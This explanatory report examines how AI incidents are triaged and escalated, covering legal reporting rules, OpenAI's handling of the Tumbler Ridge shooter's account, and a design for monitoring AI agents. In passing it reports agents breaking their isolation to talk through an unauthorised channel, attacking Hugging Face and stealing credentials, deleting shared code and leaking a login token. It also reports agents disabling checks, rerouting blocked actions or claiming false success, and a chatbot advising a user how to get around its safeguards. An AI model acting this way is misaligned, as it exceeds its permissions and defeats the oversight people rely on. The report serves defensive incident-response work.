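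The same facts can therefore lead to any of the three outcomes, whereas only two levels were defensible for Ruth, the invented patient with abdominal pain. The researchers acknowledge part of the problem, noting that the line between a near miss and a low-severity incident is not always clear. They also tried a variant in which more agents began targeting maintainers. That would trigger the pattern gate, and the combined harm would probably be enough to escalate.

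### The results for all ten incidents

| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| State-backed hackers used Claude Code for espionage in several countries | Escalate |
| Users of the chatbot Grok made sexualised images of real people without consent | Escalate |
| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm | Escalate |
| Russian military intelligence ran an influence campaign with AI-generated news | Escalate |
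| A linked network planted false stories for AI models to learn from | Escalate |
| The agent platform Moltbook left its database exposed | Alert |
| A coding agent attacked a maintainer | Alert |
| Indian police disrupted an alleged ricin plot, with AI's role unknown | Discard |
| The Israeli military reportedly used AI to choose targets | Discard |
| A man or woman whose chats OpenAI's systems had flagged carried out a school shooting | Discard |

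Two of the three discards do not follow from the written rules. The researchers discarded the military case as out of scope, even though gate 2 excludes no field of use and they estimated the case's severity at level 5. Under gate 1, an assessor with little confidence either way should keep the incident provisionally and look for more evidence. The ricin plot was such a case, but the researchers discarded it. They do raise the idea of a "hold for investigation" status for uncertain cases, and recommend a way to refer military ones elsewhere.

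The paper also gives different severity ratings for the same incident. The Grok images have a combined severity of 3 in the summary of results and 4 to 5 in the discussion. Psychological harm from chatbots has a combined rating of 4 in one place, but elsewhere the researchers write that no single category reached level 4. These differences did not affect the outcome, because both incidents also qualified at gate 6. They would have affected it for an incident that only gate 5 could catch.

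The same researchers wrote the rules, chose the incidents and answered the questions. They accept that other assessors might answer differently, but no second team repeated the ratings to measure agreement. Sensitivity and specificity can't be calculated either, because there is no reference standard for which incidents deserved an international response. The ten incidents were prominent or chosen for their difficulty, so they can't be used to estimate how many routine failures the rules would escalate by mistake. The exercise is more useful for identifying questions that assessors can't answer from the available facts, much as Gerdtz's validation study identified the written cases on which nurses disagreed.

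### What companies must report by law

California's SB 53 applies to developers of frontier models, which the act defines as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It took effect on 1 January 2026, as CalMatters (2025) reported. Developers must report four kinds of *critical safety incident*:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their alteration or theft, that results in death or bodily injury
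- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's use of deception against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows "materially increased catastrophic risk"

Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) summarises the first three, and Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) includes the fourth. The developer must explain in its report why the incident qualifies, which puts its judgment in writing.

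A California Assembly committee analysis counts the 15-day deadline from the incident. The statute, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, counts it from when the developer discovers the incident, so the deadline never applies to a failure that nobody notices. The developer has only 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of New York's RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that New York and California define catastrophic risk identically. The encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* lists essentially the same four kinds of incident as California's law. The main difference is the ordinary reporting deadline, which *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*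 (2026) gives as 72 hours.

The EU AI Act uses a broader term, *serious incident*, which covers death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of obligations that protect fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. Article 73 sets a reporting duty for providers of systems the Act classes as high-risk, and in April 2026 Gomez and colleagues expected that duty to begin that August. Article 55 separately requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay".

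| | Ordinary deadline | Shorter deadlines |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | 15 days | 10 days for a death, 2 days for disrupted infrastructure |
| California, SB 53 | 15 days | 24 hours for imminent danger |
| New York, RAISE Act | 72 hours | 24 hours for imminent danger |

Gomez and colleagues describe the European and Californian laws mostly accurately, but a few details are wrong or doubtful. They write that the EU's two-day deadline applies only to disrupted infrastructure, but Article 73(3) also applies it to a "widespread infringement" of EU law. In places they count theft of model weights in California as reportable if it causes property damage, while Davis Wright Tremaine's summary of the law mentions only death and bodily injury.

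The researchers cite section 1107 of the Labor Code for that category. LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025) shows that the reporting duty is in a separate chapter that the act added to the Business and Professions Code, so they probably took the definition from the wrong part of the act. They also write that the espionage case "triggered a red line under SB 53", but their account mentions no deaths, injuries or billion-dollar loss, so the case does not clearly fit any of the four categories.

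None of the three invented agent failures would normally be reportable in California or New York. Deleting the database injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion. The agent that disabled a test misled an engineer at a customer's company, but the deception category covers deceiving the model's developer. The odd instruction could be reportable if both agents ran inside the company that built the model, but someone would have to decide whether one message about copying notes shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

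### Triggers that wait for confirmed harm

Gomez and colleagues found several patterns in these laws that could cause serious incidents to go unreported. The most direct is requiring confirmed harm before an incident must be reported. If someone steals a model's weights, the developer may detect the theft within hours but never learn what the thief did with the weights. Under California's definition, the theft becomes reportable only if it results in death or injury. Gomez and Machado, in *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, suggest working out in advance who can observe each stage of an incident.

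Read literally, California's 24-hour rule does not solve this problem. It refers to imminent danger but applies only to a critical safety incident, and a theft that has not yet hurt anyone is not one. New York's deadline is shorter but starts at the same late point. Of the four Californian categories, only deception can apply before anyone is harmed, and it depends on the most judgment. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models handles this better because it sets a five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches, including weight theft.

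Requiring confirmed harm means escalating only when the probability of a serious case is close to 100%. If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for escalating should be a probability of 1%. Gomez and colleagues would drop the requirement only where there is little time to intervene, severe and irreversible harm is likely without action, and no single party can see both the cause and the harm.

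Under the International Health Regulations, adopted in 2005, a country must always notify the World Health Organization of smallpox, wild-type polio, a new subtype of human influenza or SARS, even if there is only one case. For other events, national officials ask whether the event is serious, whether it is unusual, whether it could spread internationally and whether it could lead to restrictions on travel or trade. If the answer to at least two of these questions is yes, they must notify the organization. They have 24 hours after their assessment to do so and do not need to confirm the cause first.

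This design combines a fixed rule for the few known dangers with structured judgment for the rest, as American trauma centres do when they add a doctor's discretion to seven set criteria. The list of known dangers works because a laboratory can identify smallpox and because experts decided beforehand that one case was enough. Gate 3 uses the same design, but its triggers are less precise. An assessor has to decide whether a chatbot's help was "expert-level", or whether a stolen model offers "significant uplift in misuse risk". Developers could settle the second question by listing in advance which models would qualify if stolen.

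### Incidents judged one at a time

At the peak, Grok's users generated about 6,700 sexualised images an hour. Gomez and colleagues thought a single image might rate level 2 or 3, too low to escalate, though the series drew investigations in 12 jurisdictions. California's thresholds refer to a single incident, and neither SB 53 nor the EU's definition of a serious incident has a rule for combining related incidents.

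EU financial regulation has a rule for recurring incidents. Under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), banks and other financial firms must check every month for incidents with the same apparent root cause. If such incidents within a six-month period together meet the criteria for a major incident, the firm must treat them as major. For example, a faulty component might lock 30,000 different customers out of a large bank's payment app on each of four occasions in five months. No single failure passes the threshold of 100,000 affected clients, but the four together affect 120,000.

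Gomez and colleagues adapt this rule at gate 4, with a time window that depends on what the incidents share:

- 30 days for a technical cause, such as the same model or dataset
- 60 days for a similar use or group of users
- 90 days for the same behaviour in different models

These windows failed on one of the ten test incidents, the Russian influence campaign. Analysts connected its parts months or years after they happened, when the windows had already closed, and the rules have no way to reopen them. The parts were also linked by a common adversary, which is not one of the three listed connections. Intelligence analysts and journalists found that link, and three of the four database entries involved had left no meaningful trace in any AI developer's systems.

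Grouping incidents by cause also requires people to agree on the cause, and the students who looked for the decisive step in long agent runs usually disagreed. A bank can usually trace an outage through its own systems, but an AI developer cannot see its competitors' incidents. Gomez and colleagues cite a count in which more than a third of recent AI incidents have no known developer. A company can reliably look for shared technical causes in its own products, but finding patterns across companies requires a central body with access to everyone's reports.

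### Thresholds nobody can measure

Some legal thresholds are hard to apply because they require a legal conclusion. Before reporting a breach of "obligations under Union law intended to protect fundamental rights", a provider has to know which obligations apply and what counts as breaching each. A court can take months to decide that, which is time an engineer reading a log doesn't have. Gomez and colleagues recommend choosing measurable substitutes for such thresholds before incidents happen and testing them on realistic cases.

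DORA shows what such substitutes look like. An incident is major if it affects a critical service and meets numerical thresholds for its impact, such as:

- more than 10% of clients, or more than 100,000 clients, affected
- a duration of more than 24 hours
- effects in at least two EU member states
- an economic impact above €100,000

Two analysts with the same figures should reach the same answer. A bank has most of the figures in its own records, but AI developers often do not. They can count conversations but rarely learn whether a user later went to hospital.

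Numerical thresholds can also exclude serious cases. A model failure that caused $900 million in property damage, without injuries or deception of the developer, would fall outside all four of California's categories. The numerical descriptions of level 4 on the MIT scale have a similar gap, because they cover tangible losses but not emotional dependence or loss of dignity. The scale also provides no way to rate the Grok images that depicted children as more severe than those of adults. Measurable criteria therefore work best as a minimum, with a person free to escalate a case that meets none of them.

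### Rules for events, applied to continuing harm

*Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, a shorter paper on the same test, treats rules built around single events as a separate pattern. One example is psychological harm from chatbots, which has no clear start or end. OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 500,000 people, showed risk factors such as psychosis, mania or suicidal thoughts. Because ChatGPT is available worldwide, the harm always crosses borders, so an assessor who applied gate 6 every week would escalate every week. If the assessor stopped escalating, a sudden rise could go unnoticed.

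Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring*, in which some harm is expected to continue and an abnormal change in its rate triggers escalation. Financial firms already monitor fraud this way. A bank expects some fraud every month and escalates when losses exceed an agreed range.

Whether such a trigger works depends on how much data there is. If a company checks n users a week and the normal rate is r, it should expect about μ = n × r cases. Chance variation is about √μ if the cases are independent, so a reasonable upper limit is

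L = μ + 3√μ

Suppose the normal rate is 0.07% and the true rate rises to 0.08%, an increase of one seventh.

| Users checked each week | Normal count | Upper limit | Expected count after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 70 | 95 | 80 |
| 1,000,000 | 700 | 779 | 800 |

The rise would usually look like chance in the smaller sample, but in the larger one it would trigger an escalation in most weeks. Public incident databases are far too small for this method, so the researchers expect that developers will have to pool their data to get reliable baselines.

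The choice of baseline also matters. If a company compares each month with the previous month and tolerates increases of up to 10%, a harm that grows by 5% a month never triggers an escalation, though it more than doubles in 15 months. Against a fixed baseline, the same growth would exceed the 10% limit in the second month.

Developers would also need common definitions. OpenAI counts users with certain risk factors, while Anthropic has counted conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, and found severe forms in fewer than 1 in 1,000. These figures measure different things, so neither can be a baseline for the other. Gomez and colleagues therefore propose agreeing on categories first, then measuring continuously, and setting tolerances last. A statistical rule can detect that harm has risen above its usual rate, but people have to decide whether the usual rate was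 acceptable, and at present each developer in effect decides that for its own product.

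## Case reports from companies that run AI systems

Developers decide for themselves how much continuing harm to tolerate and which individual cases to report outside the company. The best documented reporting decision is one OpenAI made in June 2025 about a ChatGPT user. Although the case concerned a person's threats rather than an agent's failure, the staff had much the same task as an on-call engineer, because software had flagged something alarming and they had to decide who else needed to know.

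### The account OpenAI banned

Over several days that June, Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager in British Columbia, described scenarios of gun violence to ChatGPT. An automated system flagged the messages, and about a dozen employees debated what to do, according to The Wall Street Journal's *OpenAI Employees Raised Alarms About Canada Shooting Suspect Months Ago* (2026). Some thought the messages might signal real violence and urged OpenAI's leaders to alert Canadian police. The leaders decided against it, and the company banned the account.

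On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home, then five students and a teacher at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, and then herself. The Government of British Columbia (2026) reports that 27 people were wounded.

O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, explained the decision in a letter to Canada's minister for AI 16 days after the attack. The reviewers had to decide whether the account broke OpenAI's usage policies and whether to refer it to the police. They found a policy violation, but not the "credible and imminent planning" that OpenAI required for a referral.

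The ban didn't end the conversations, because Van Rootselaar opened a second account. OpenAI's software for detecting banned users who return missed her, and the company found the second account only after her name became public. A patient whom a nurse wrongly puts at level 3 is still in the waiting room, where someone may notice a change, but OpenAI lost track of the user it had been worried about when it banned her account.

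### Was the rule too strict?

The attack came eight months after the ban, so even someone who had known in June exactly what Van Rootselaar would do could not have called it imminent. On a literal reading, the leaders may have applied a faulty rule correctly.

The threshold formula has no separate term for imminence. Imminence matters mainly because a distant threat leaves time to gather more evidence before acting. That is a good reason to wait if someone keeps monitoring the threat, but OpenAI had closed the only account it was monitoring.

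OpenAI has since changed its criteria in a way that supports this reading. O'Leary writes that the criteria are now more flexible, because a user may pose a risk of imminent violence without discussing the target, means and timing in a conversation. OpenAI says it would refer the account it banned in June 2025 under the new criteria. It said this after it knew about the attack, so the statement is weak evidence of what its reviewers would do with a similar account today.

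O'Leary dates OpenAI's work with outside experts on the criteria to "several months ago", so some of it probably came before the attack. If the looser criteria were already in use by then, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had recently banned for violence, and might have found this one in time to call the police. The letter does not mention such a check.

### Or did people misapply a vague one?

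Staff can't measure "credible" and "imminent" the way they could a temperature or a pulse. OpenAI's staff knew from the rule what to ask, but they had to judge the answer, and people who discussed the same messages disagreed. When a rule leaves this much to judgment, the result depends on who has the final say. The Australian nurses who rated written cases had similar trouble, and agreed least about psychological distress and disturbed behaviour.

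*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports the plaintiffs' claim that two OpenAI employees who reviewed the shooter's account considered the threat credible and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. British Columbia's own lawsuit, filed in California in September 2026, alleges that the company's leaders rejected this advice. *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history* (Weichel, 2026) quotes the province's claim that one telephone call "could have prevented the tragedy". No court has tested these allegations.

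Thirty lawsuits filed earlier that month go further and allege that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and is led by Chris Lehane, overruled the safety staff. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) also reports the company's denial. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, says that Lehane had no part in the original decision, that public relations played no role, and that the investigators and the legal department report to Kwon.

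In the triage systems in Denmark and Ontario, a nurse may raise a patient's level but not lower it. If OpenAI's leaders did reject their reviewers' advice, its process was the reverse, because reviewers who were worried could only recommend a referral and leaders could stop it. That arrangement reduces false alarms but increases misses. It can make sense if reviewers recommend far too many referrals, but OpenAI has not published how many they recommend or how often leaders refuse.

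A US federal judge has ordered the release of Van Rootselaar's conversations with most redactions removed, according to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026). The conversations may help outsiders judge how credible the threat looked in June 2025, but they would still need OpenAI's internal records to learn how its leaders applied the rule.

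### What hindsight hides

Readers of this story know how it ended, and they never hear about the flagged users who harmed nobody. Suppose, using invented figures, that a company's staff review 5,000 accounts for violent messages in one year and five of the users later attack someone.

| | Later attacks someone | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff urge a call to the police | 4 | 396 | 400 |
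| Staff do not | 1 | 4,599 | 4,600 |
| Total | 5 | 4,995 | 5,000 |

Staff had given a warning in four of the five attacks, so any leader who ignored them will look reckless to a journalist who starts from the attacks. But a leader who starts from the 400 warnings will see that 99% of them concerned people who attacked nobody. If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, calling the police becomes worthwhile when 1% of warnings are right, which is exactly the rate here.

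The calculation also assumes that a call to the police prevents the attack. The Wall Street Journal reports that officers had already visited Van Rootselaar's home several times over mental health concerns and had temporarily removed guns. If the police could stop only one in ten of the attacks they were warned about, the benefit of a warning would fall from 99 to 9.9, and the threshold would rise from 1% to 1 / (1 + 9.9), or about 9%. But if an attack that kills eight people is 9,999 times as bad as a needless police visit, the threshold is only 0.1%, even with the same one-in-ten chance of success.

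The Tumbler Ridge case reveals a specific fault in OpenAI's old threshold. A rule that requires an imminent threat can exclude a likely attack that is still months away. This fault would exist even if most of the users who worried reviewers turned out to be harmless. The case provides only one entry in the first column, so it cannot show whether the threshold was too high overall.

OpenAI is better placed than outsiders to fill in the rest of the table. It could mix this account with others from the same month and have reviewers who don't recognise it rate them all under the old and new criteria. This would show how many extra referrals the new criteria produce for each case like this one, but not how many of those referrals were right, because the company seldom learns what its users do offline.

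### The revised procedure and its 200 referrals

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes the procedure as it stood in April 2026.

| Stage | Who or what decides | Possible results |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Software, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists | Flag the account or conversation |
| Review | Trained staff, who read the flagged activity in context | Dismiss it, give it low priority, ban the user or escalate |
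| Investigation | Further review using "structured criteria", with mental health and behavioural experts for difficult cases | Notify the police if the risk is "imminent and credible" |

Fixed rules and models do the first sorting, and people make the decisions with the most serious consequences. The key phrase is almost the same as in 2025, so the main change is in what evidence counts as meeting it. Reviewers can easily check whether a user named a target, but they are more likely to disagree about whether a user who named none is dangerous. The new criteria will probably miss fewer attackers but produce more false alarms and less consistent decisions.

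We can learn little about this trade-off from the results so far. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, but Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no earlier figure for comparison. Without one, outsiders can't tell whether referrals increased, and an increase could come from looser criteria, better detection or more users. The company also did not say which countries received the referrals or how many led to arrests.

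OpenAI wrote that the referrals were helping to disrupt violent plots, and linked to two news reports. One concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of using ChatGPT to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. He left custody on 13 August with an electronic bracelet after the police had held him for 54 days. His detention therefore began around 20 June, so OpenAI made this referral before the quarter it is supposed to illustrate. He denies guilt, and his lawyer objects that OpenAI gave investigators his messages without ChatGPT's replies.

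Police forces rarely ask OpenAI for information in an emergency. According to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*, governments made 28 emergency requests for user data in the first half of 2026, or about 14 a quarter. The referrals outnumber these requests by roughly 14 to one, so whether the police learn of a threat made to ChatGPT probably depends far more on OpenAI's own triage than on police enquiries.

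In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports of suspected child sexual exploitation to the American clearing house, roughly 300 times the quarterly rate of referrals for violence. One likely reason is that US law requires companies to report apparent child abuse imagery. Software can also match a file against a list of known images without judging the user's intent. No such list exists for threats, since the same sentence may come from a novelist, a frightened student or someone planning an attack.

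### The case against reporting more users

After the shooting, Canadian ministers pressed OpenAI to change its practice and threatened regulation. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, the Canadian law professor Michael Geist opposes requiring companies to report more of what users write to the police. He argues that if the standard is too low, innocent people could face police investigations or worse. The duty would also be hard to confine to chatbots, because the same reasoning applies to email, text messages and documents stored online, and companies would then have to monitor almost everything people write.

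Any estimate of the damage a false alarm can do should include these harms. An engineer who wakes a colleague over a harmless software fault disturbs the colleague's sleep, but a company that reports a harmless user may bring armed officers to the home of someone already in distress. OpenAI told The Wall Street Journal that it weighs this distress, and users' privacy, against the risk of violence. If the farmer in the Brazilian case is innocent, a false alarm deprived him of 54 days of freedom, though if he is guilty, the referral may have saved his son.

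Geist argues that OpenAI should be judged on whether its process was sound and whether it followed that process. This is fairer than judging it by one outcome, but OpenAI could have followed its process perfectly and still missed this attack if the rule excluded any attack that was not imminent.

Geist mainly proposes that companies be required to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their reports to the police. If the standards turned out to be too strict, governments could set uniform ones. OpenAI has promised a safety report every six months from early 2027. Rijo notes that the company has not committed to particular figures, such as referrals by country, so it can decide which findings are meaningful. Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are those who profit from them.

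Courts may settle part of the question first. In November 2026, OpenAI asked a federal judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits, arguing that it had no duty to warn the police and that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots. McIntyre describes the opposing argument of Mark Stacey, whose wife died at the school. California requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten, and Stacey argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist.

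The ruling will affect how companies weigh the two errors. If they can be sued for a missed attacker but not for a needless report, they will have a reason to report far more people than the evidence justifies. If the duty begins only once staff have read a conversation, a company could avoid it by having staff read fewer conversations.

### Whether the shooting was an AI incident

Gomez and colleagues discard the Tumbler Ridge case at the first gate of their framework because they judged that AI was not a cause of the attack. The OECD's *OpenAI Sued Over ChatGPT's Alleged Role in Deadly Canadian School Shooting* (2026), an entry in a public incident monitor, labels the same case an AI incident. The entry's explanation, apparently written by software, is that the use of ChatGPT allegedly led directly to the shooting.

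The disagreement is partly about facts. The lawsuits allege that ChatGPT engaged with Van Rootselaar's violent fantasies. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* cites a Mother Jones report that the chatbot advised her on how to get around its own safeguards to obtain information about violent scenarios. If the chat logs confirm this, the answer at the first gate could change. Outside assessors had to answer a question about cause without the conversations, which OpenAI had all along, so a discard made on that basis should be provisional.

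The first gate also leaves out the part of the case that matters most for triage. Regardless of what ChatGPT wrote, OpenAI's software detected a possible danger, its staff discussed it, and the company did not pass it on. A framework limited to what the AI system caused will exclude such a case even when there is much to learn from how people handled the warning.

### When a company does not know that its agents have failed

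OpenAI had a flagged case to decide in June 2025, but a company running agents may not know that there is anything to triage. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of OpenAI, reports that about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through an unauthorised channel.

About 700 of the agents then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. They ran code on its production servers, stole internal credentials and copied private code. Agents also gained administrator access to OpenAI's own research systems. According to the campaign, OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible, and realised this only after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack publicly.

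This incident was plainly serious, and a fixed rule would have suited it well, since any message between isolated agents breaks the isolation, whatever the message says. A rule against stealing credentials is also easy to write. But better severity levels would not have helped OpenAI during that week, because a rule works only on events that the monitoring software can detect, and an unauthorised channel is likely to be one that nobody thought to monitor.

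The incident also makes the invented scheduling agent's odd instruction look less trivial. An engineer who saw only that message could reasonably close the case. But if the agents had exchanged thousands of other messages, the number of messages would be a stronger warning than the content of any one. A rule can count messages, but a person would still have to find out what the agents were doing.

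Both of these cases became public because people outside the company were hurt or attacked. A similar failure that an engineer caught in time, or that damaged only the company's own systems, might never have become public. Public cases therefore overrepresent failed triage and can't be used to estimate how often companies triage correctly.

A company's own count of serious incidents has a similar weakness. A low number may mean that its agents rarely fail badly, or that weak monitoring missed the failures.

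## Designing escalation for AI agents from this evidence

A company that wants better triage for its agents first has to allow for how rare serious failures are. Suppose its agents complete 10,000 runs, ten of which contain a serious failure, and software flags those ten as accurately as nurses using the ESI identify patients who will need intensive care. Wandl and colleagues put the nurses' sensitivity at 81.5% and their specificity at 81.7%.

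- Serious failures caught: 0.815 × 10, or about 8
- Serious failures missed: about 2
- False alarms: 0.183 × 9,990, or about 1,830

Only one in 225 flagged runs is serious, whereas one in three patients flagged as urgent was critically ill when a tenth of all patients were. Engineers would spend about 300 hours reviewing the flagged runs, at ten minutes each, to find eight failures. Within Wandl and colleagues' confidence intervals, the software could raise anywhere from 1,140 to 2,810 false alarms.

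If a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, escalating a run is worthwhile only when its chance of being serious is at least 1%. The average flagged run has a 0.44% chance. Specificity would have to be about 99.3% for one alarm in ten to be real, assuming the same eight failures were caught.

Some software already comes close to that. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has an "auto mode" in which classifiers decide whether each action may go ahead. gu-log (2026) gives the error rates from Anthropic's own tests, for the first stage alone and for the full system. Applied to 10,000 actions, ten of them dangerous, they give these counts:

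| Filter | Caught | Missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESI accuracy for intensive care | 8 | 2 | 1,830 |
| Auto mode, first stage only | 9 | 1 | 850 |
| Auto mode, full system | 8 | 2 | 40 |

The second stage removes about 810 false alarms and adds roughly one miss. This is worthwhile if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, and it remains worthwhile until a miss is nearly 800 times as bad.

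But these rates apply to single actions, and an agent may take hundreds in one run. If errors are independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.4% per action means that 33% of harmless 100-action runs will set off at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰). The miss rate of 17% comes from only 52 real cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 9% and 30%. *Measuring the Permission Gate*, an independent test on 128 deliberately ambiguous tasks, found a much higher miss rate than Anthropic had reported, particularly because auto mode left file edits unmonitored.

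### Should software close cases by itself?

People who would automate triage argue that there are too many runs for people to read. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that OpenAI's monitoring software covered tens of millions of internal coding runs in five months. Even ten million would be about 67,000 a day, and reading each for one minute would take about 140 people working full time.

People also become careless when nearly everything they check is harmless. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reports that users approve 97% of the permission requests they see. According to Hyrax, human testers in Anthropic's comparison stopped 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, while the classifier stopped 937. The testers blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic sells the product, so it has an interest in the result.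 Still, anyone proposing a monitoring plan that depends on people approving one command after another would have to explain why their reviewers would do better.

PagerDuty (2026), which sells software for alerting engineers, has an AI agent investigate AI incidents first. The alerts often come from a language model that scores another agent's answers, so they show only that something may be wrong. PagerDuty's agent checks whether the score has recovered, reads the failing runs, looks for recent code changes and recommends what to do. In the company's example, the agent found a real but minor decline in a chat assistant's choice of tools, and recommended closing the incident with some follow-up work. PagerDuty wants the agent to decide which incidents need a person, but gives no figures for how many serious incidents the agent misses.

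Microsoft takes the opposing view in its guidance on responding to AI incidents: "Good severity frameworks guide judgment; they cannot replace it." A wrong answer about medicine is worse than a wrong answer about trivia, even if the model made the same kind of mistake. Severity depends on who is affected and how, which an agent's log often doesn't show. In the MIT pilot, two experts agreed poorly on severity. That gives Microsoft's view some support, but it also means that asking a person does not guarantee a consistent answer.

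Microsoft also writes that unnecessary escalation does little harm, while delay can do a great deal. This is true when one engineer raises a concern, but not when a filter produces 1,830 false alarms, because each of them delays the serious cases in the same queue.

There are so many logs that software must read them first, but that is not a reason to let software close the doubtful cases too. OpenAI's monitor sent people about 1,000 conversations in those five months, or about seven a day, and many came from the company's own deliberate tests. People can read that many carefully. It is harder to know which conversations the software should have sent but didn't.

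### A procedure in seven steps

The procedure below has three levels: call a person now, review the same day, or close for now. Software handles the bulk of the work, and people answer the questions that rules can't reliably settle.

| Step | What happens | Kind of decision |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any event on a short list goes to a person at once | Fixed rule |
| 2 | Measurable danger signs raise the level | Fixed rule |
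| 3 | A reviewer answers one bounded question | Structured judgment |
| 4 | Anyone may raise a level | Free judgment |
| 4 | Lowering a level takes a second reviewer and a written reason | Structured judgment |
| 5 | Every case returns for triage after a set time | Fixed rule for the timing, structured judgment for the review |
| 6 | Cases with a shared cause become one case | Fixed rule for matching records, structured judgment for the cause |
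| 7 | Reviewers audit a random sample of closed cases | Fixed rule for the sample, free judgment for the reading |

### What software can decide alone

An event belongs on the list at step 1 if software can detect it without judging anyone's intentions and a single occurrence justifies an interruption. The always-notify list for diseases such as smallpox works for the same reasons. Some entries could come from Anthropic's internal log of its agents' misbehaviour. In one case, an agent misread an instruction and deleted branches of a shared code repository. In others, agents uploaded an engineer's login token to an internal computing cluster and tried to change the structure of a production database. The OpenAI incident is a reason to add any message between agents that the company has isolated from one another.

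An event should not have to cause harm to be on the list. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) collects 487 public records of events involving agents. In 336 of them, an agent based on generative AI acted, and only 81 of those involved realized harm. A trigger that required harm would have missed the other 255. The share without harm is probably higher inside companies, since harmless failures seldom become public. The registry also includes 92 safety failures in which nobody was attacking the system, so a list of only known attack methods would be too narrow.

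Every entry adds false alarms. If an entry goes off wrongly in one run in 1,000, it adds ten false alarms per 10,000 runs, and twenty such entries would add up to 200. When an entry goes off, software can often suspend the agent's access as well as call someone. Suspending access does little harm if the alarm is false and limits the damage if it is real. Microsoft likewise advises containing a problem before investigating it.

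The danger signs at step 2 are weaker evidence, so they only move a case up to same-day review. Reasonable signs include an agent switching off a check, retrying a blocked action by another route, or reporting a success that the log contradicts. Even a crude list can be useful, as Milà and colleagues' keywords were, but a company should first test each sign on old logs to see how many false alarms it raises.

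*Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (Boston, Hanson and colleagues, 2026) shows how such rules can fail. The researchers ran an unfinished AI system for checking financial documents 220 times and used fixed rules to sort their monitors' findings. The rules sent 243 of 10,453 findings to people, which the researchers present as a 43-fold reduction in work. But all except 23 of those 243 came from a fault in the test set-up, which counted hidden computer files as missing documents.

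The researchers had also planted one error in each of 100 sets of documents. Their monitors produced the same pattern of findings whether or not an error was present, because the system treated every document as an invoice and the resulting noise hid everything else. A company that measured only the reduction in workload would have considered these rules a success. A company also needs to plant known failures of its own and count how many reach a person.

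Anyone designing escalation for AI agents also has to decide how many errors to accept. *Prehospital triage accuracy in a criteria based dispatch centre* notes that experts have agreed on acceptable rates for trauma care but not for dispatch, so there is no standard dispatch figure to borrow. The paper reports overtriage of 78% and undertriage of 4.6% at an ambulance dispatch centre.

### One question for a reviewer

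At step 3, a person reads the cases that software has flagged but not already sent to someone. Raters have generally agreed more on narrow, concrete questions, so the reviewer answers only one: if the agent did this again with all the access it has, could it cause harm that nobody could undo? The reviewer can answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell", and "cannot tell" counts as "yes".

The form should supply facts that the log lacks, such as what a disabled test protects and which customers use the system. It should also require the reviewer to mark each danger sign as present or absent, because blank boxes are ambiguous in eCTAS.

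Anthropic's figures give another reason to ask few questions. Hyrax reports that users who approve 97% of single requests reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code proposes. The plans may be worse than the commands, but a plan also shows what the agent is trying to do, which a single command seldom does. A reviewer should therefore judge a whole case, with the agent's task stated at the top.

### Raising a level and lowering one

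The phlebotomists who outpredicted a Danish triage scale at a glance could not have written down a rule for what they saw. Step 4 allows for such impressions by letting anyone raise a level without proving a case. Dong and colleagues report that nurses who overrode the level calculated by the Canadian software eTRIAGE could give an explanation as loose as "impression of higher acuity". An explanation like that is enough to raise a level, and the company can later check which loose impressions were right.

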